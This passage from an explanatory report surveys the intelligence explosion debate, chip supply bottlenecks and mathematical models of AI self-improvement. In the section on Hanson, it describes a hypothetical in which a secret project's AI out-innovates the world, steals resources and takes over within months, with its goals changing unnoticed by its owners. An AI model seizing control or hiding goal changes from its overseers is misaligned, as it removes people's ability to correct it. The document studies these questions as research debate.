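The chip production loop is slower still. A new factory takes years to build and needs scarce equipment. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and one machine can weigh 165 tons. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, puts ASML's output at about 70 machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030. Making the chips for one gigawatt of AI computing takes about 3.5 machines. Roughly 700 machines should exist by 2030,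 so they could supply at most 200 gigawatts, and only if they made no other chips.

Shortages of memory and electricity can also delay new AI hardware. Epoch AI found that in 2025 four AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of a key packaging technology, but only about 12% of advanced logic chips. Extra capacity to make logic chips would help little without more memory, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Each AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, so a company may have to wait for a power plant or a grid connection before it can use its new chips.

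AI can shorten some of these delays. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip printing several times as fast. But people still have to build the factories and lithography machines, and automating most of that work would require robots far more capable than today's.

### How fast the supply of chips is growing

Even with these delays, computing power is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. The data contain some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

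The growth comes from making more chips as well as better ones. Performance per chip has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). If that rate still holds, the number of chips must also be growing about 1.6-fold a year to give 2.5-fold growth overall. Some of the improvement came from using less precise numbers, which take less work to multiply. Chips have gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4, so little is left to gain that way.

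For some uses, better designs add more than measures of arithmetic speed show. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. When computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, about 60% of it is less than a year old. If supply keeps growing this fast, a better design can therefore make up much of the world's computing power within a year or so of entering mass production.

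None of these figures measures AI's contribution. Companies have achieved this growth mostly by spending more on factories, chips and data centres, so it isn't evidence that AI's improvements to hardware have started to reinforce themselves.

### Why the slower loops could matter more in the end

Software can improve faster than hardware, but it needs chips to run on, and its gains may run out first. Suppose AI makes training methods ten times as efficient within a year and then finds no further improvements. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, hardware will have contributed about as much after two and a half years, and more after that. Extra chips also let researchers run experiments they previously lacked the computing power for, which may lead to more software improvements.

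Forethought estimates that, before reaching physical limits, the software loop could raise effective compute by a factor of about 10¹³, the chip technology loop by 10⁶ and the chip production loop by 10⁵, with a further factor of 10⁹ if industry could capture all the sun's energy in space. On Earth, the two hardware loops together could raise it by 10¹¹, which is less than software alone, and they would exceed software only if production moved into space. These estimates are very rough, and the one for software is especially hard to check because nobody knows how efficient a learning algorithm can be.

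A stronger argument for the hardware loops is that production can compound without new inventions. If robots could build and run everything needed to make more robots and chips, doubling the number of robots could double output. Software researchers must keep finding new ideas. Forethought therefore gives the production loop about an 80% chance of sustaining accelerating growth by itself, the highest of the three loops, compared with about 50% for software. These estimates assume that the work is already fully automated and that regulation and conflict don't get in the way. Scarce raw materials could also keep output from doubling when the number of robots does.

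## Arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Forethought's 50% estimate for the software loop depends on whether a better AI researcher makes a proportionately better successor. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists debated this long before AI could do research, and their arguments show which facts would settle the question.

### Chalmers's three premises

Good made his case for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided it into premises that an opponent can reject one at a time. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. In simplified form, the premises are:

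1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will soon follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will soon follow.

Chalmers adds to each premise the condition that there are no "defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage, a ban, or an AI that doesn't want a successor. He considers unwillingness and deliberate prevention the most likely defeaters. His timescales are cautious. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. His conclusion could therefore be true without an explosion that compresses years of progress into months.

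The first premise requires that people can reproduce human intelligence. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people could eventually simulate, and that if blind evolution produced intelligence, engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too.

The second premise requires the method that produces AI to be "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, and neither is brain simulation, because a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Language models are produced by machine learning, so this premise is easier to defend now than it was in 2010.

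The third premise requires the step to repeat, with each machine building a significantly better one until the gains add up to AI++. Chalmers shows that an ability narrower than general intelligence, such as programming, would be enough if it helps a system create successors with proportionately more of it. But an explosion in programming would matter much less if other abilities, such as scientific judgement, did not improve too. That is a real possibility for current AI, which does best on tasks with checkable answers.

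### Why a better designer is not enough

Even if Good was right that a machine smarter than people would design better machines than people can, it doesn't follow that each new machine will be as big an improvement as the last.

A hypothetical scale shows how machines could keep building better machines without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose the best human designers score 100, and a designer with a score of *x* can build a machine with a score of *x*/2 + 60. People build a machine that scores 110, which builds one that scores 115, which builds one that scores 117.5. Better designers build better machines, and each machine builds one better than itself, but no machine reaches 120.

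Chalmers fills the gap with an extra premise, the "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In the example, the first machine is 10% better than its human designers, but the machine it builds is only 4.5% better than the one they built. Under the proportionality thesis, its successor would score 121 instead of 115. If every generation gained another 10%, the 49th would score more than 100 times as high as people. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach AI++.

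Even then, the speed depends on how long each generation takes. At three months each, which is Forethought's estimate for training a leading model, 49 generations would take about 12 years. Faster progress would require shorter generations or larger gains. Chalmers expects AI+ to run on much faster hardware than the brain, which would reduce the time spent thinking but not necessarily the time needed to run experiments or build new chips.

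Chalmers offers only slight evidence for the proportionality thesis. He argues that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without designing anything comparable, and it isn't obvious that his advantage as a designer was small. These objections defeat the example but don't show that the thesis is false. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case and calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

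The thesis is also hard to test because intelligence has no agreed unit. As Chalmers points out, if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Intelligence that grows 10% per generation on the first scale rises by the same number of points each generation on the second. A test therefore needs a quantity with a practical meaning, such as the compute needed to reach a certain pretraining loss.

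### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky had defended the idea of a rapid explosion since the 1990s, and argued for it at length in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restates the question as one about returns on reinvestment. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1.

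The speed of an AI's self-improvement would depend on both how much each improvement contributed to further ones and how long that took. The same was true of the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor, where *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission caused, was 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and it grew that slowly only because some were released late. With the same *k* and no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects an AI's returns to be high and quick, because it could rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

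His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection worked on our ancestors' brains by the same process for millions of years. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the later stages should have taken far longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor with a smaller brain, to *Homo erectus*. If constant pressure from outside produced steady gains, he argues, a mind that improves itself should speed up, because each gain also makes it better at improving itself.

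One objection is that natural selection may have favored better brains more and more strongly, which would hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky accepts that this selection pressure probably increased but thinks the increase can't hide much. A mutation that raises its bearers' reproductive success by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of 500,000 it needs about 875 generations to do so. If the benefit of each new mutation had become much smaller, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

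Hanson instead thinks people outdid other primates mainly by sharing culture. Once brains were good enough to pass on what others had learned, knowledge could accumulate, so a modest change in the brain could have had enormous effects. If he is right, human success is weak evidence about the returns to building better brains.

The fossil record also can't show how much more intelligent one ancestor was than another, and it includes nothing more intelligent than humans. Yudkowsky answers that there is no known reason for increasing intelligence to become sharply harder at the human level. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, so he sees plenty of room for a better design. That is a good reason to expect machines to surpass people, but it doesn't show how quickly one machine could improve the next.

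He also predicted that a self-improving system would either get stuck without outside help or start growing rapidly, with perhaps only a narrow range between the two. AI has been speeding up its own kernels and training code by modest amounts for several years. Because engineers have constantly helped these systems, their modest progress doesn't refute the prediction, but it suggests that the stage in which people and AI improve AI together can last for years.

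### Hanson's case for many small, shared innovations

Hanson objects mainly to a "local" explosion, in which one project overtakes everyone else. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of it, which he compares to the plot of a comic book about a supervillain. In this scenario, a small team discovers a powerful new architecture and keeps it secret. The team's AI then quickly finds related innovations, becomes better than the rest of the world combined at innovating or stealing resources, and takes over within days to months.

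Robin Hanson gives 15 reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, including that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference in 60 years of AI research and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. He thinks brains resemble cities and economies, which depend more on a mass of useful detail than on an overall plan. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* also records his view that living things and industry progress through lots of little things, and that intelligence probably does too. If so, a project that improves itself alone would fall behind a world full of people and machines that share their improvements.

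Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) adds that advances rarely come in one large jump or improve many abilities at once, and that powerful ones rarely stay secret for long. A local explosion needs an advance that does all three. He puts the probability that all this happens and the AI's goals also change radically without its owners noticing at much less than 1%.

Yudkowsky replies that whether one AI project pulls far ahead of the others depends on how easily improvements spread. The country with the most knowledge doesn't pull ever further ahead, because others can copy what it knows. Chimpanzees couldn't copy human genes, so they fell further behind. If AI projects have similar designs and trade ideas, they will improve together, but a project with a secret method that doesn't fit other systems could pull ahead of the rest.

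Events since Hanson listed his reasons support parts of both positions. The transformer, introduced the following year, mattered more than his remark about architecture would suggest, but its inventors published it and the whole industry adopted it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind survey by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, reports that most gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from many small changes adding up. But AI companies now keep much of their research secret, which makes a lasting lead more likely.

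Progress could also explode without one project leaving the rest behind. Yudkowsky notes that Hanson himself predicted the world economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year once machines can replace human workers. Hanson's objection is therefore more about whether one company or system could take control than about whether progress could become extremely fast.

### Thorstad's objections to sustained growth

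Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that self-improving machines, whether built by one project or many, will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they surpass people by orders of magnitude. He argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, for example, a well-known model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had, but its growth slowed.

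One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody replaces the fish, so the easy ones go first and the rest take longer to catch. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put far more people and money into the work as research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Using AI instead of people wouldn't replenish the supply of easy ideas.

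But AI could increase the number of researchers. The human research workforce can't keep multiplying, whereas a company can run copies of an AI researcher on every chip it can spare and upgrade them all when it has a better model. Progress slows only if ideas get harder to find faster than research effort grows. Thorstad's examples show that ideas do get harder to find, but they come from a time when humans did the research.

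How much the copies would add is disputed. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) answer Thorstad with a model that assumes research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. A commenter objected that running more copies of one AI is not like hiring more people, who each bring their own ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that hires people has to hire less and less able ones as it works through the pool of talent. The commenter answered that a company staffed entirely by such copies would entrench that engineer's blind spots. The copies would also have to share the chips used to test their ideas, so how much they add depends partly on the compute available for experiments.

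Thorstad also cites bottlenecks as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. As with Gemini's kernel, the part that stays slow limits the gain from speeding up the rest. But AI could work on that part next, and speeding it up would ease the limit. AI could probably speed up code sooner than mines, factories and power stations.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction. The best circuits had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers were 33 million times as intelligent in 2022 as they were in 1972.

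This argument depends heavily on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means expected odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure how much faster a better model makes AI research, which is the useful measure for an intelligence explosion.

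Thorstad concludes that the hypothesis is improbable, not that it is impossible. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply that a weaker version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* likewise rejects the most extreme scenarios but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety. Compressing a few years of progress into a few months would count as an intelligence explosion in this weaker sense, and it requires much less growth than the version Thorstad disputes.

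### Chollet on intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence is always specialised and develops through a body, an environment and a culture, not in a brain alone. He wrote that human intelligence is "specialized in the problem of being human", and noted that children who grow up outside human culture don't develop it. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

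Yudkowsky answers in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the theorem hardly matters, because the real world is not a random mixture of all possible problems. He gives the example of predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, an old rule of Laplace's sets the probability of heads at

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Before the first toss, this rule gives one half, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two thirds. It works for any bias, even if the bias isn't known in advance, so it is more general than always guessing 73%. A person is more general still and would notice if heads and tails alternated. All of these methods fail if the past can't be used to predict the future, but people don't live in such a world, and an AI wouldn't either.

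Chollet's point about environments is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky says he knows of no major AI researcher who thinks intelligence can work independently of its surroundings. He cites AlphaGo Zero, which needed only three days to surpass the best human players. But the rules of Go are a complete environment that takes little computing power to simulate. An AI researcher's environment consists largely of training runs, which take chips and time. Chollet's argument is a good reason to expect experiments to limit the speed of self-improvement, but it doesn't show that an explosion is impossible.

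The environment in which an intelligence works can also improve. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence. But he argues that science has been accelerating because it produces its own tools. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. AI could add to this feedback even if no single system became a genius in isolation.

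### How far away the limits are

Physics limits how energy-efficient computing can become. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and does 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second uses about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, over 100 million times as much. The true gap is smaller because each operation erases many bits, but it is still large. Forethought estimated that chip technology could improve a millionfold, or about 20 doublings.

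Intelligence has a theoretical ceiling as well. Genewein and colleagues use "Universal AI" as their endpoint. It is a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every explanation a computer program could express and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No real computer can run it, because there are infinitely many such programs, so it doesn't show how intelligent a machine with realistic compute could be. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the limit.

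Distant physical limits leave room for exponential or even faster growth, which can continue for many doublings and still end before reaching them. They don't guarantee such growth, however, because progress may stall far below them, as it does at 120 on the invented scale.

Computational complexity could cause such a stall. Finding the best setting for a row of on-off switches by trying every combination takes twice as long for each extra switch, so a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more. Yudkowsky describes how self-improvement could stop if all progress were like this. If the return on work is its logarithm to base 10, an AI that invests 1,000 units gets back 3, and reinvesting those 3 raises its total return to only about 3.001.

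But an AI only needs a better design than the one it has, not the best possible one. Evolution produced the human brain without trying every arrangement of neurons, and AlphaEvolve improved Google's scheduling without testing every possible rule. The assumed limits may also be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve a basic problem in logic grows exponentially with the problem's size in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it among the recent results of AI systems. If one is correct, the problem is easier than most experts assumed, though it could still be very hard.

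### Routes from human-level AI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They define ASI as AI that is more capable than large organisations of people. The routes are more compute, a new kind of AI, large groups of cooperating agents, and recursive improvement. Since these could all happen at once, superintelligence might arrive without an intelligence explosion.

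One estimate of growth in effective compute combines three trends from the past decade. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, which together make about 11-fold growth. The estimate rounds this down to 10-fold a year, or 10 billion-fold over a decade. The two hardware trends imply nearly 4-fold annual growth, but Epoch AI has measured only about 2.5-fold annual growth in new computing capacity since 2024. At that rate, with algorithmic efficiency still growing 3-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 560 million-fold in ten years.

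The effect of such growth on AI's abilities is uncertain. If each new ability takes exponentially more effective compute, abilities will improve only steadily, but if they keep pace with effective compute, they will grow exponentially. Recursive improvement could make growth faster still. Genewein and colleagues also say that growth might slow if high-quality training data runs out, although models may be able to generate more through simulations and interaction with the world. They add that more advanced AI may need so much compute that it cancels out the efficiency gains from better algorithms.

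In finite natural systems, such frictions usually turn accelerating growth into an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Genewein and colleagues write that nobody knows where the curve will start to flatten for AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

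## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

Whether self-improvement speeds up or runs out depends on how much a better AI speeds up the work on its successor. Most mathematical models start from one equation:

*dA/dt = k × A^r*

*A* measures how good the AI is at AI research, usually as the amount of research it can do with a given amount of compute. If *A* doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. *dA/dt* is how fast *A* is rising, *k* sets the overall speed, and *r* is the returns to research.

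If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed at which it rises, so *A* grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as *A* rises. If *r* is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and *A* reaches infinity in a finite time.

### How much the exponent matters

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year. The table shows the value of *A* for three values of *r*.

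| Year | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year the three values are so close that a rough measurement might not distinguish them, but after four years the highest is more than 160 times the lowest.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gives a formula for exponents above 1. If *r* = 1 + 1/*n*, then after *t* years

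*A = (n / (n − t))^n*

With an exponent of 1.2, *n* is 5, so *A* is 5⁵ = 3,125 at year 4 and 50⁵, over 300 million, at year 4.9. The singularity comes at year *n*, which is year 5 for this exponent and year 100 for an exponent of 1.01.

A small error in *r* can therefore move the date by decades. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that if *r* is certainly above 1 but could be arbitrarily close to it, a singularity is certain, yet the average wait is infinite. In their model, discoveries also arrive at random, and a forecast made a month before the singularity is as uncertain, relative to the time left, as one made a year before.

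These equations can be useful even if they fail before *A* becomes infinite. If the curve for *r* = 1.2 held only until year 4.5, it would still have described a 100,000-fold gain.

### Where the exponent comes from

To work out what *r* might be, researchers usually turn to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress:

*dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)*

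*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* (delta) is how productive each one is. The other two constants are penalties that keep progress from rising in proportion to effort.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If it were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. At 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as fast, because some of them do the same work and all of them have to coordinate.

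The exponent *β* (beta) represents how quickly ideas get harder to find as *A* grows. If it were 0, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing by the same percentage every year. At 0.6, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate they can achieve by about a third, so a fixed number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones argued that technology had kept growing steadily because the number of researchers had grown too.

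AI changes the equation because better software amounts to more researchers. If AI does all the research, the total amount of labour is the compute for running AI researchers, *C*, times their efficiency:

*L = C × A*

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

*dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)*

With a fixed stock of chips, *δ* × *C^λ* is a constant, equivalent to *k*. The exponent *r* is 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is above 1 exactly when *λ* is greater than *β*. Runaway growth therefore requires the extra labour from better software to more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

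With *λ* at 0.8 and *β* at 0.6, *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then provides enough labour to speed up research by 74%, but new ideas also become harder to find, which reduces that faster pace by a third. Percentage growth ends up 15% higher than before the doubling. If the two values are swapped, *r* is 0.8 and progress slows down.

Many papers use the letter *r* for the ratio *λ*/*β* instead, which is 1.33 in the first case. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Both versions of *r* pass 1 at the same point, so the condition is the same, but their values aren't interchangeable. Published estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1.

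### More researchers or better ones

In this model, AI becomes cheaper to run but not more intelligent. When *A* doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher, but their ideas are no better. Ord (2026), who works on AI governance at Oxford University, calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Ord regards it as roughly a lower bound on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

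In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to counting researchers this way. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much an AI gets done per unit of compute on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do. A runaway feedback loop requires both to improve fast enough, and extra efficiency can't make up for a lack of capability, or vice versa.

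If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall output, as in Amdahl's law. In the strictest case, where every task is indispensable, a team whose AI can do 90% of the tasks can get at most ten times as much done, by moving all its people to the remaining 10%. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and total AI labour stays the same.

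This is consistent with Ord's lower bound, which assumes an AI that can already do every research task as well as a person. Until AI can do that, rapidly falling running costs are not enough to cause an explosion.

### Generation time

All the equations so far treat feedback as continuous, as though every discovery immediately improved every AI researcher. In practice, a company has to test a discovery and often train a new model before the benefit arrives. Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with a series of steps, each lasting one generation time.

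If every generation takes the same amount of time, *A* can't become infinite by any date, however fast it grows, because only a finite number of generations will have passed and each adds a finite amount. Suppose *A* starts at 2 and each generation squares it, a far larger gain than anyone has observed. At three months per generation, it goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in the first year. After two years, or eight generations, it has 78 digits but is still finite.

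Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time only if they shorten quickly enough. Halving the length each time is enough. But if the generations last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, the total time grows without limit, although the first million generations take only a little more than 14 years.

Ord's theorem states that a singularity occurs if, and only if, the generation times have a finite sum and *A* rises beyond every limit as the generations go on. Doing much better on one condition can't compensate for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases:

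- Generations last 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, and each multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. There is no singularity.
- The *n*th generation lasts 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/*n* to *A*. There is a singularity, after about 101 years.

These cases also show that whether growth leads to a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it is. If *A* starts at 1 in both, then after four generations, or just over two years, it has 620 digits in the first case, where it never becomes infinite, and is about 3 in the second, where it eventually does.

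### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation with a fixed exponent, growth is either exponential or slower, or it leads to a singularity. Other equations allow something in between. Moravec also tried

*dA/dt = A × (1 + log A)*

where log is the natural logarithm. Here percentage growth keeps rising, but slowly enough that *A* is finite on every date. Starting from 1, it passes 10²³ by year four, when the curve for *r* = 1.2 has reached only 3,125. Ray Kurzweil, whose book made the Singularity famous, preferred an equation of this type because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

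Smooth equations rarely produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, and a slight change in the formula brings the singularity back. When feedback comes in steps, this kind of growth is the normal result, as in the example where each generation squared *A*. Ord concludes that it is more likely than the standard equation implies.

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by adding a delay to Jones's equation. They assume that researchers must wait a fixed time before using an improvement, and prove that any such delay removes the singularity. With a delay of three months and a *λ*/*β* of about 1.39, which they chose only for illustration, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain in 6.4 months and a trillionfold gain in another 6.4 months.

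The proof doesn't cover systems in which some of the feedback is immediate. For example, an agent that rewrites its own tools can use the new versions within seconds. Ord replies that such fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains soon run out if the underlying model stays the same.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, presented an early model of the feedback loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that computing costs halve every four years when the computer science community stays the same size. If AI doubled that community, costs would halve in two years instead. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, who would make computers cheaper still.

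In Solomonoff's model, the date of the singularity depended on spending. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as the whole human community had, research capacity became infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51, so spending 100 times less made the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff warned that an infinity usually means the equations no longer hold, but he thought a hundredfold increase in research capacity within the 11 years was very likely.

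Ord gives a simpler version. Digital researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They now run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so there is a singularity at year four.

Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months, which is also Forethought's estimate for training a leading model. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, so after 3.75 years the computers are 16 times as fast. The fifth doubling would have taken about six weeks without this limit, but it takes three months, as does every later one. At year four, when speed would otherwise have become infinite, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. Speed then keeps doubling four times a year, so it grows 2⁴ = 16-fold annually.

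The minimum doubling time turns the singularity into exponential growth, although the final rate, in doublings per year, is eight times the starting rate. That final rate depends heavily on the minimum chosen. Growth would settle at fourfold a year with a six-month minimum and 4,096-fold a year with a one-month minimum.

Growth settles at a constant rate only if each generation brings the same proportional gain. If the gains increased, as in the squaring example, growth would keep accelerating despite the minimum. But *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, points out that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily make the next one shorter. Checking each new system may also take more resources.

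Researchers disagree about how low the minimum generation time could go. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that more efficient algorithms could repeatedly shorten training runs, so that progress keeps accelerating. Ord agrees that generation times could fall a long way but expects each loop to have some minimum. Redesigning an agent's tools can take seconds, developing better pretraining takes months, and replacing today's lithography machines could take decades.

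Ord considers it plausible that growth in an explosion would first be exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI shortened the generation time. It would settle into a much faster exponential once generations could not get any shorter, and finally level off as AI approached some limit.

The middle of this process could easily look like the start of a singularity. A measure of AI whose growth rate rose by ten percentage points every month would never become infinite. But under the standard equation, growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would suggest that infinity was approaching. Nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from a limited stretch of data without knowing the form of the equation. The generation time is more informative, and Ord suggests requiring companies to report it.

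### Loops that are too weak alone

AI can improve more than software. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computers as producing knowledge at a rate that depends on the world's total computing power. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge. Together, these two modest effects produce a singularity.

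Moravec first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, but later thought this too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He was surprised to find that a singularity still follows if computing power grows only as the square of knowledge.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, extends this idea to a whole economy. It models a network of research fields in which progress in one helps the others. For instance, better chips run more AI researchers, who can then improve both software and chips. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

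Software and hardware feedback loops can together make progress accelerate even when neither could alone. Suppose that each doubling of research effort in software yields 0.6 doublings of software efficiency, and likewise for hardware. With only one loop, doubling the effort makes the AI workforce about 2^0.6 = 1.5 times as large, which is less than the doubling needed to sustain the pace, so progress slows. With both loops, the workforce becomes about 2^1.2 = 2.3 times as large, so progress accelerates.

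But the size of the AI workforce depends on software efficiency times hardware performance. If AI divides its time between the two in fixed shares, doubling the workforce doubles the effort in each. The gains add up to 1.2 doublings, which makes the workforce 2.3 times as large, more than the doubling that produced them. Runaway growth then requires only that the two returns add up to more than 1, so each can be well below 1. Finding that the software loop is too weak by itself would therefore not rule out an explosion.

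Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation, based on recent trends, in which software research is fully automated but only 5% of research in other fields is. The simulation reached a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks, meaning tasks AI can't yet do, don't change the outcome as long as automation spreads to those tasks quickly enough.

The six-year figure is less convincing than the general result. Ord's objection applies to any model with continuous feedback, and it matters more for hardware, where a new chip takes a year or more to arrive in large numbers. Such delays would rule out infinite growth and postpone the acceleration, but the feedback loops would still strengthen each other.

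### Limits on working in parallel

Under Jones's equation, a company could also speed up research without limit by adding researchers. With *λ* at 0.8, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 63,000 times as fast, finishing a year's work in about eight minutes.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. Some calculations in a training run also have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once but don't make any single run finish sooner.

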